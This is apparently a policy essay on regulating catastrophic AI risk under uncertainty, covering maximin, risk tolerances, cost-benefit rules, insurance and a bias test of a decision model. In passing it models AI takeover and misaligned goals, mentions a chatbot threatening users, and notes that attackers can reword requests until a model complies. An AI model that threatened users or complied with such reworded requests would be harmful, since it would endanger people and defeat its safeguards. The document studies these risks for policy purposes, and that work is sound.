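In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) argues that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, though he concedes that AI is more uncertain. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires.

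Tokson also argued that experts can break an extinction scenario into parts and separately estimate how likely it is that someone will build AI more capable than people, that its goals will conflict with human goals, and that it will then destroy humanity. Each part has some precedent, such as programs that beat people at chess, or species that died out after people arrived. Multiplying the probabilities gives the total. This helps to show where people disagree, but it doesn't narrow the answer much. If each probability could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the total could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%.

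Treating every unknown step as a coin toss doesn't help either. Growiec and Prettner use this formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ that it takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals conflict with people's from the start, and p₄ that goals which start out right later go wrong and nobody can correct them. Setting all four at 50% gives a 19% chance of extinction. Someone who knew just as little could instead set the chance of extinction itself at 50%, more than twice as high.

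Much of the dispute is about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on anyone who wants to restrict AI. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price places it on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a heart attack could be fatal, while criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Both standards could be right for AI, the doctors' for investigating a warning and the courts' for banning a technology, since investigating is far less drastic than banning.

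### When the disagreement changes the decision

The worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which a policy against it is worth its cost. The policy passes if

p > C / (r × L)

where p is the probability of the disaster, C the cost of the policy, r the share of the danger it removes and L the value of what the disaster would destroy. Suppose that extinction would kill 8 billion people and that averting each death is worth $10 million, roughly the American nuclear regulator's figure. L is then $80,000 trillion, without counting future generations. Two invented policies would need these probabilities:

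| Policy | Cost | Share of the danger removed | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and incident reports | $10 billion | 1% | 1 in 80,000 |
| A long halt to frontier AI development | $100 trillion | 10% | 1.25% |

Both median estimates, 0.38% and 3%, are far above the threshold that would justify the testing policy, so the disagreement between the two groups is no reason to reject it. The halt would cost about as much as the world produces in a year, and it would be justified at 3% but not at 0.38%. If each death were valued at only $1 million, both policies' thresholds would be ten times as high, and only the testing policy would be justified at either median.

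The most doubtful number is r, the share of the danger that a testing rule would remove. Nobody has shown that such a rule would remove even 1%, and a rule that removed none would be worthless however likely a catastrophe is.

Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. A 1 in 10 million chance of extinction equals 800 expected deaths among people now alive, so removing it would be worth up to $8 billion. Airlines can measure their accident rate because they make tens of millions of flights a year. The developer of a new kind of AI would have no such record and could not show that it was that safe, so a government that demanded such proof would in effect be banning it.

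### Evidence as a reason to wait or to regulate

Better evidence about AI risks may not arrive just because regulators wait for it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding too much proof can lead regulators to neglect risks. Researchers learn most about harms that are easy to measure or have happened before, and companies choose which failures to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation.

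Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers work and what they document. When evidence is thin, regulators may have good reason to postpone a ban, but they also have reason to require reports, which would supply some of the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of the second kind, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States one. California's SB 53 added several later that year.

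They say such rules usually cost little. That is fair for paperwork, but less so for outside tests that delay a release. Reports also can't show how likely an unprecedented event is, although they can reveal warning signs.

The two sides disagree less about what to do next than their arguments suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They object mainly to drastic interventions, which they think could make matters worse.

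### Maximin when probabilities are missing

Another response is to choose without probabilities. Sunstein, who argued in 2002 that frightened people neglect probability, has since considered when it is reasonable to decide without it. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) argues that regulators sometimes face Knightian uncertainty, and suggests AI as a possible case. Economists such as Milton Friedman denied that such uncertainty exists, arguing that one can infer a probability from anyone's choices. Sunstein replies that this doesn't show that the person choosing knows the odds, since one can also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors.

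The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin plausible when people cannot assign probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can guarantee, and would find the worst outcomes of other options almost impossible to accept. Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to regulation and added that the threat must be realistic.

The next table compares two hypothetical policies, with harm in millions of deaths. Delaying AI causes 5 million deaths because new medicines arrive late, but it leaves people better prepared if they lose control of AI. There is a 90% chance that AI proves safe. The chance of losing control is either 1% or 0.1%, which leaves a 9% or 9.9% chance of serious accidents.

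| Policy | AI proves safe | Serious accidents | Loss of control | Expected harm at 1% | Expected harm at 0.1% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0 | 2 | 1,000 | 10.2 | 1.2 | 1,000 |
| Delay | 5 | 5 | 100 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 100 |

A regulator who minimizes expected harm would delay if the chance of losing control were 1% and go ahead if it were 0.1%, with the switch at about 0.5%. A regulator who follows maximin would delay in both cases, because the worst outcome of delaying is 100 million deaths and the worst outcome of going ahead is a billion. If nobody can say whether the chance is above or below 0.5%, a regulator can still apply maximin but can't tell which choice minimizes expected harm.

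### Lost benefits and dangerous precautions

Maximin gives that answer because only the worst case of each option counts. Suppose that going ahead would also save 50 million lives if AI proved safe. The worst cases would stay the same, so a regulator using maximin would still delay, even though at the higher risk going ahead would now save about 35 million lives on average. Sunstein gives the example of a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin requires banning it, which makes little sense if society can easily bear the loss.

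A precaution can also have a terrible worst case. Suppose someone points out that a pandemic might kill 1.1 billion people while AI is delayed, and that AI would have stopped it. A regulator using maximin would then have to let AI go ahead, even if the chance of such a pandemic were one in a billion.

Real precautions involve less far-fetched dangers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that wrongly rejecting a proposed treaty to halt work towards superintelligence could lead to extinction, while wrongly signing it could deprive a country of AI's medical and economic benefits and leave it behind rivals that ignored the treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes conditions in which two countries would race because each feared being overtaken, even though both expected the race to end in ruin. A country that halted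 alone might therefore lose the benefits of AI and fall behind its rivals without preventing the catastrophe.

Past uses of maximin also give reason for caution. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster recommended it for decisions about nuclear power, and in 2006 Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for it. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. In Germany, the coal plants that replaced reactors probably killed far more people than the reactors would have.

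Maximin also cannot guide a government that faces many possible catastrophes. If the government spends whatever it takes to rule out one of them, it may have nothing left for a lesser disaster that has a 90% chance of happening.

Sunstein therefore thinks the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and the precaution does not require giving up too much. With advanced AI, the worst cases may differ greatly, but so may the gains. He nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a real catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting would be imprudent, even if some of them turn out to be excessive. He admits that decision theory cannot determine how strong the measures should be.

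Sunstein also accepts that regulators usually know something about a probability. An official might believe that a risk lies between 1% and 5% without being able to say where. If a policy is worth its cost at 1%, the official can adopt it without maximin or a more exact estimate.

Outcomes that nobody has thought of are harder to handle. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives a condition for choosing a safe option that looks worse across the foreseen outcomes. The safe option's smallest advantage in unforeseen outcomes, multiplied by the weight given to those outcomes, must exceed its disadvantage in the foreseen ones. If the disadvantage is 5 and the smallest advantage is 200, the weight must be above 0.025. Someone still has to choose the weight, but the condition makes that judgement explicit.

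### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction an ideal planner, acting for all of humanity, would accept in return for faster growth. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover. After a takeover it might grow by 30% a year, but there is a probability p that everyone dies immediately. The planner adds up future wellbeing, giving each year about 3% less weight than the year before, and accepts the gamble if

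(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀

where W₁ is total wellbeing with fast growth and no extinction, and W₀ is total wellbeing without a takeover. The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable extinction risk in the model | The same if life is worthless at 1% of today's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
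| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 (main case) | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | About 1 in 87,000 | 0.5% |

When risk aversion is 1 or less, wellbeing can rise without limit, so enormous wealth can compensate for a large risk. Above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, and people already near it gain little from growth.

The last column shows that the acceptable risk also depends heavily on a less visible assumption, the level of consumption at which life would be no better than death. The published results imply that Growiec and Prettner set today's consumption at about 47,000 times this level. In their main case, people therefore already enjoy 99.5% of the greatest possible wellbeing. If the level is 1% of today's consumption instead, the same equations give an acceptable risk of about 6%, up from 0.28%.

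They also calculate that, with risk aversion of 1, the planner would pay 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Their equations give about 19% for a 1% chance and 2% for a 0.1% chance. Two percent of the world's present consumption is more than $1 trillion a year.

Growiec and Prettner say that even at the very low risk the AI researcher Yann LeCun assigns, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption. But LeCun's figure is below 0.01%, while their calculation uses a combined chance of about 2%, which applies only if AI has already taken over. For a 0.01% chance of immediate extinction, the equations give a payment of about 0.2% of consumption.

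They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But their figures are prices for removing the risk completely, which nobody can do. The figures do not show how much risk the next billion dollars would remove.

Still, the case for more spending doesn't depend on their assumptions about growth. As in the earlier calculation for Britain's AI institute, even a tiny reduction in risk could be good value. If $1 billion lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, each expected death averted would cost $125,000. However, no one could measure such a small reduction.

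### The problem of tiny probabilities

Reasoning of this kind can justify almost anything if the harm is large enough. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens to kill a vast number of people otherwise. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the tiny chance that it is real does not outweigh the value of the wallet, the stranger can threaten more deaths.

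Arguments about extinction can take the same form, because extinction would also prevent future lives. If ten quadrillion people would otherwise live, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. Almost any policy might raise or lower the risk by that much, and no evidence could distinguish a chance of one in a trillion from zero. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such reasoning would make preventing extinction everyone's top priority all the time.

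*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* recommends that, before acting on the product of a catastrophe's probability and its harm, people be confident of a minimum for the probability and a maximum for the harm. They should also look for other hypotheses with equally large products, which may include an opposite danger. Halting AI might prevent an extinction that AI would cause, but it might also allow one that AI would have prevented. If evidence cannot show which remote chance is larger, neither is a reason to act.

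Growiec and Prettner put a ceiling on wellbeing when risk aversion is above 1. This stops their planner from gambling everything on a chance of limitless wealth, but the planner may still give up a lot to avoid a tiny risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, the planner would give up 30% growth to avoid a 1 in 80,000 chance of extinction.

Price points out that experts' probabilities are far from tiny, which answers this worry for the total risk from AI. But a single safety test might change the total by only one part in a billion, so the problem can return when officials decide on individual measures. A whole programme of tests is easier to judge, because researchers can at least look for evidence of its combined effect.

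### Higher estimates in 2026

Several people who have worked at leading AI companies gave high estimates in autumn 2026. An Anthropic safety researcher put the risk of AI killing all humans above 10% over the next ten years (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, 2026). Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put it at one in three over the same period but said that it depended on what people did next (EconoTimes, *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three*, 2026). Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, calls such scenarios absurd but accepts that AI is already doing harm.

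If the higher estimates are even roughly right, nobody can dismiss the danger as a tiny probability. Even the $100 trillion halt would pass the test in the earlier example, provided it removed a tenth of the danger. But these estimates don't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because they come from a few people who chose to speak publicly and who have no record of predicting extinctions.

There is better evidence about when very capable AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that several independent methods now give earlier dates, and that optimists and pessimists have moved closer together. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can demonstrate skill at predicting clearly defined AI milestones. In the four-step formula, raising the chance of arrival from 50% to 90% raises the total from 19% to 34%, even if the estimates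 for the other steps stay the same. Those steps, which concern control and goals, remain the most disputed. The 2026 work warns against waiting for experts to agree, because they may not do so until events have settled the question.

### When a focus on the worst case is reasonable

Focusing on the worst case is reasonable when there is credible evidence that it could happen and nobody can tell whether its probability is high enough to change the decision. The precaution should also be a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent, and the worst outcome it could cause should be less severe than that harm. The argument for precaution is stronger if the harm would be irreversible and waiting would not resolve the uncertainty in time to act.

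Reporting duties and outside tests come close to meeting all these conditions. A long halt to frontier AI meets fewer of them, because it would sacrifice large benefits and might fail if rivals continued. Its supporters therefore need to argue that catastrophe is fairly likely. Many of them do, so they are not neglecting the probability, though they may be wrong about it.

The same focus is a bias if no information about probability or cost would change it. Someone who would demand the same halt whether the chance of extinction was 10% or one in a billion is neglecting probability. So is an official who treats the risk as zero because experts cannot agree whether it is 0.4% or 3%.

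## Methods for setting AI safety priorities by the size of the risk

To avoid dismissing a disputed risk or demanding the same precaution at every probability, an official has to decide how much risk is too much. The most direct way is to set a risk tolerance, which is the maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity over a given period. For example, an AI company might set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year on the chance that its models contribute to an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

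The period matters as much as the other two parts. If "1 in 10,000" meant the chance of failure per conversation, a service that handled a billion conversations a day could fail 100,000 times a day and still comply.

American nuclear regulators have had numerical safety goals since 1986, and aviation has stricter limits. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They found no such number in the EU's AI Act or any other major set of AI rules.

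A single limit on probability cannot suit harms of very different sizes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends mapping likelihood against severity. A government might accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 for an accident with 100 deaths and 1 in 100,000 for one with 10,000 deaths, so that each contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year. For the extinction of 8 billion people, the same rule gives a yearly limit of 1 in 80 billion, which no test could verify.

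### Tolerances in company policies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Raman and colleagues wrote their recommendations partly to help those companies. They advise adding safety margins, comparing each risk with a suitable baseline and consulting people outside the company, and they ask for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". Their first draft covered only dangerous capabilities. After discussions with outside experts, they added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption, so they clearly think thresholds can cover diffuse risks too.

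Few companies have come close to defining a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 company policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, and nine companies scored below 10%. Some policies, including OpenAI's, specified a severity of harm, and xAI's figure was "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". But no company said what probability of such harm would be unacceptable.

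The scores were low partly because the researchers used a demanding standard, which one of them had helped write. They also graded written policies, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse. But none of the policies contained a probability, which anyone can check by reading them.

Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that a capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on outside factors such as who wants to misuse the model. Many companies also consider marginal risk, but they measure it from different baselines. If the baseline is what competitors already do, standards can slip without any company making a large change. For example, if five companies in turn each raise the accepted level of risk by 10%, the last will accept 61%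 more than the original baseline.

### Meeting a limit with invented numbers

Adding a probability to a policy achieves little if the company can also choose the estimates that go into it. Suppose two analysts check a model against the limit of 1 in 10,000 per year:

| Estimate | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try to use the model for an attack each year | 2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the safeguards fail to stop a group | 10% | 5% |
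| Chance that a group then succeeds | 1% | 0.1% |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100,000 |

The first analyst estimates a risk 20 times the limit, and the second estimates a tenth of the limit. Because there is no record of such attacks, nobody can show which estimate is right, and the company has good reason to prefer the lower one. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare disasters may give only a very broad range. A limit can still help if the company has to publish its estimates, because outsiders can then challenge the weakest one.

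Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the acceptable failure rate and the conditions of use, and a statistical test to check the system against them. Counting failures would take too long, because showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million trials without a failure. Their test makes small random changes to an input and records the system's confidence in its leading wrong answer each time. It then fits a bell curve to those scores to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. The estimates were within 1% of the exact failure rate on networks small enough for researchers to calculate it.

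The method suits a car's braking system better than a chatbot. The scores do not always follow a bell curve, and Levy and Perl give the example of language models that receive text with typing errors. The test also covers only accidental failures. A terrorist can keep rewording a request until a model complies. If the failure rate is one in a million, even a million random attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

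### Cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes

A government can use a risk tolerance to judge when a risk is too high, but not to find the cheapest way to reduce it. American agencies compare measures under Circular A-4, guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the White House's Office of Management and Budget first issued in 2003. In 2022, Phillips-Robins proposed adding instructions on catastrophic risk. Agencies would estimate probabilities even when they were very uncertain, but would also have to justify in words any policy that depended on a tiny chance of enormous harm. Under a separate executive order, agencies would have to report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field. At the time, there was no public regulatory analysis of the value of pandemic prevention or rules for dangerous AI.

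Relying on accident records alone can understate a risk, because very rare events can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose that a technology causes an accident with 10 deaths once every 10 years, one with 1,000 deaths once every 1,000 years and one with 100,000 deaths once every 100,000 years. Each kind contributes one expected death a year. A century of records would probably include only the smallest kind, so an analyst who relied on them would miss two-thirds of the expected harm.

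OMB issued a revised circular in November 2023. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft, thought two decades of research justified a substantial update. But in January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 version. Robinson noted in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that a similar revision of Circular A-94, which covers federal spending, had not been withdrawn.

The change matters most for harms that develop slowly. The 2003 version uses discount rates of 3% and 7%, while the revision used 2%. Preventing $10 million of harm 50 years from now is worth $3.7 million today at 2%, but only $340,000 at 7%. The 2003 version does let agencies deal with unknown probabilities by calculating how large an uncertain benefit would have to be to justify a rule's cost. A similar calculation gave the threshold of 1 in 80,000 for AI safety tests.

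The White House still requires these analyses. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) reports a proposal to exempt tax rules from them. But the circular applies only to formal federal regulations, and Congress has passed no frontier AI safety law for agencies to carry out.

The Supreme Court has also sometimes let agencies round a small, uncertain risk of disaster down to zero, as Phillips-Robins notes. In 1983, it allowed nuclear regulators to license reactors on the assumption that permanently stored waste would release no radiation, partly because the regulators had considered the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere. Rounding down is far more harmful when the possible disaster is very large. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that 10 million people will die amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per death averted, eliminating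 that risk would be worth $1 billion a year.

### Compulsory insurance

Companies have their own reason to neglect large disasters, because they cannot lose more than they own. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $100 million. A safety measure that cost $500 million a year and halved the chance would reduce the expected harm by $1 billion a year but the owners' expected loss by only $50 million, so they would have no financial reason to adopt it.

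Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that compulsory insurance could help. Insurers could charge riskier developers more, inspect them, fund safety research and refuse to cover those that take too few precautions.

Developers may not buy enough insurance unless the law requires it. Trout cites research showing that people tend to underinsure against rare disasters, partly because they think they are safer than average. Studies have found similar biases among managers of firms, though most of the research is on consumers. Managers also tend to stay in their jobs for only a few years, so a rare accident will probably not happen while they are in charge.

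Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Insurers have sometimes failed to prevent this, or have charged too little to win customers. Trout therefore favours requiring only a few large developers to buy insurance, and only against catastrophes. They would preferably use a specialized insurer that they owned together, and none could use an insurer that it owned by itself. Trout works for an AI insurance company, and the AI insurance industry would gain from such a law.

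The amount of cover limits how much insurance can change a developer's incentives. If the developer in the example had $300 billion of cover, halving the risk would save it about $200 million a year ($150 million in premiums and $50 million in its own expected losses), which is less than the $500 million the measure would cost. The measure would pay for itself only with $900 billion of cover, more than six times what insurers paid for all the world's natural disasters in 2024.

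Insurers may neglect the rarest disasters too. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so they don't have to hold enough for a 1 in 1,000 catastrophe. Insurance also works only where someone can make a claim. Nobody could claim after human extinction, and people who have gradually lost trust in the news would struggle to prove what a particular developer owed them.

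### Scenarios for dangers nobody has listed

Insurers cannot price a danger that nobody has thought of, and companies cannot set a tolerance for it. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular process in which one team writes detailed accounts of possible disasters and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. In the paper's mathematical model, an estimate based only on past disasters leaves out everything that has not yet happened, and scenarios gradually fill in the missing part.

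Their precedent is American terrorism insurance. In 2024, a federal programme asked insurers to consider a car bomb in Atlanta that scattered radioactive caesium. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. Insurers had to estimate claims for damaged property, lost business and injured workers, but not the probability of the attack. Insurers can look up the buildings they cover in Atlanta, but they have no records from which to estimate the probability of an AI disaster that has never happened.

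Vivid detail may also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. Davies and Roy-Stang's 2025 review of biases that could affect AI safety describes an experiment in which 85% of participants thought a woman named Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a replication, 58% made this mistake, but only 17% did when they could consult two other people. Scenario teams risk the same mistake, since each detail they add makes a story less probable. Having underwriters discuss their estimates in small groups might help. Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to temper both exaggerated fears and complacency, but they support this with a model, not a trial with real analysts.

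### Dividing a budget when the probabilities are uncertain

Even with a list of dangers and rough estimates, a government still has to divide its money. Suppose it has $6 billion to spend on three AI risks over ten years. All the figures here are invented:

| Danger | Deaths if it happens | Probability over ten years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack with AI help | 1,000,000 | 0.1% to 2% | 1,000 to 20,000 |
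| AI cyberattack on power and hospitals | 20,000 | 10% to 30% | 2,000 to 6,000 |
| Widespread harm from AI medical advice | 10,000 | 30% to 50% | 3,000 to 5,000 |

For each danger, the first $1 billion spent prevents 10% of the expected deaths. The second through sixth billions prevent another 6%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 1%, respectively.

If the government knew the probabilities, it could follow the rule of equal returns. With only ranges, it can test every split of the money against all eight combinations of the ranges' high and low ends. For each one, it works out how many fewer deaths a split would avert than the best split for that combination. It then chooses the split whose largest shortfall is smallest, a rule that economists call minimax regret. Unlike maximin, this rule includes the benefits lost by taking a precaution.

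| Billions spent on biological, cyber and medical risks | Deaths averted if the biological risk is low and the others high | Deaths averted if the biological risk is high and the others low | Largest shortfall in any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 | 240 | 4,800 | 1,960 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 1,320 | 4,900 | 880 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1,660 | 4,620 | 540 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1,920 | 4,000 | 900 |
| 0, 3, 3 | 2,200 | 1,000 | 3,900 |

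The best choice is to spend $3 billion on biological attacks, $2 billion on cyberattacks and $1 billion on medical advice. It doesn't avert the most deaths in either column, but it never falls more than 540 deaths short of the split that does. A government that thought only about the worst disaster would choose the first row and could fall short by 1,960. One that rounded the chance of a biological attack down to zero would choose the last row and could fall short by 3,900.

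The answer depends heavily on the ranges. If the highest credible probability of a biological attack were 0.2% instead of 2%, the same rule would allocate at most $1 billion to biological attacks. An agency that wanted a larger budget could exaggerate the top of its range, just as a company could understate a risk to meet a tolerance. The share of deaths that each $1 billion prevents is also uncertain, so a full analysis would need a range for that too.

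### Training people and presenting choices better

These methods help only if officials use the numbers properly. Kunreuther and colleagues found that people need good comparisons to tell small probabilities apart, which is a reason to show officials several risks side by side. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest comparing safety measures by cost per life saved, because people often respond weakly to scale. In one experiment, people would give $80 to save 2,000 birds and only $88 to save 200,000. Their review cites evidence that graphs help people use background frequencies, but no evidence that cost comparisons make people respond more to scale. The evidence comes from subjects other than AI, and they call for tests on decisions about AI.

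In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested training on professional risk analysts, though for a different bias: confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. They recruited 71 analysts, more than half of those who assess national risks for one European country, and 118 master's students. In a session of about 40 minutes, participants heard an explanation of common biases and discussed a business case adapted from the *Challenger* launch decision.

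Both the analysts and the students showed less confirmation bias after the training, on questions about national risks and on other subjects. The analysts had also shown less of it than the students before the training. But everyone received the training, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice, and the study does not show how long the improvement lasted. It also does not show that training would reduce zero-risk bias or probability neglect, which people can show without misjudging the evidence.

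### An AI model and the landfill problem

Officials might also ask an AI system to compare the options. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* tested Jev, a model that makes quick choices for other software, in autumn 2026. In the version of the landfill problem where complete cleanup prevents fewer cancers, Jev ranked a more effective plan first in all 500 trials and complete cleanup last in 97.6% of them. In the original survey, 58% of people ranked complete cleanup last.

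Jev did worse on an edited problem, a choice between a programme that eliminated a risk and one that prevented more harm at the same cost. It chose the more effective programme in 82.6% of trials overall. The share was 99.6% when that programme was listed second and 65.6% when it was listed first.

Jev may have done well on the original problem because it had seen that problem before. On the Linda problem, it was right in all 500 trials of the familiar version and wrong in all 500 trials of an edited one. The landfill test also used only one edited problem, so its 500 trials show only how consistently Jev answers that particular question.

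An agency could reduce the effect of order by asking Jev each question with the options in both orders and averaging the probabilities it gives for each option. On the edited problem, the average would have favoured the more effective programme by about 60% to 40%. Davies and Roy-Stang similarly recommend giving each policymaker the options in a different random order.
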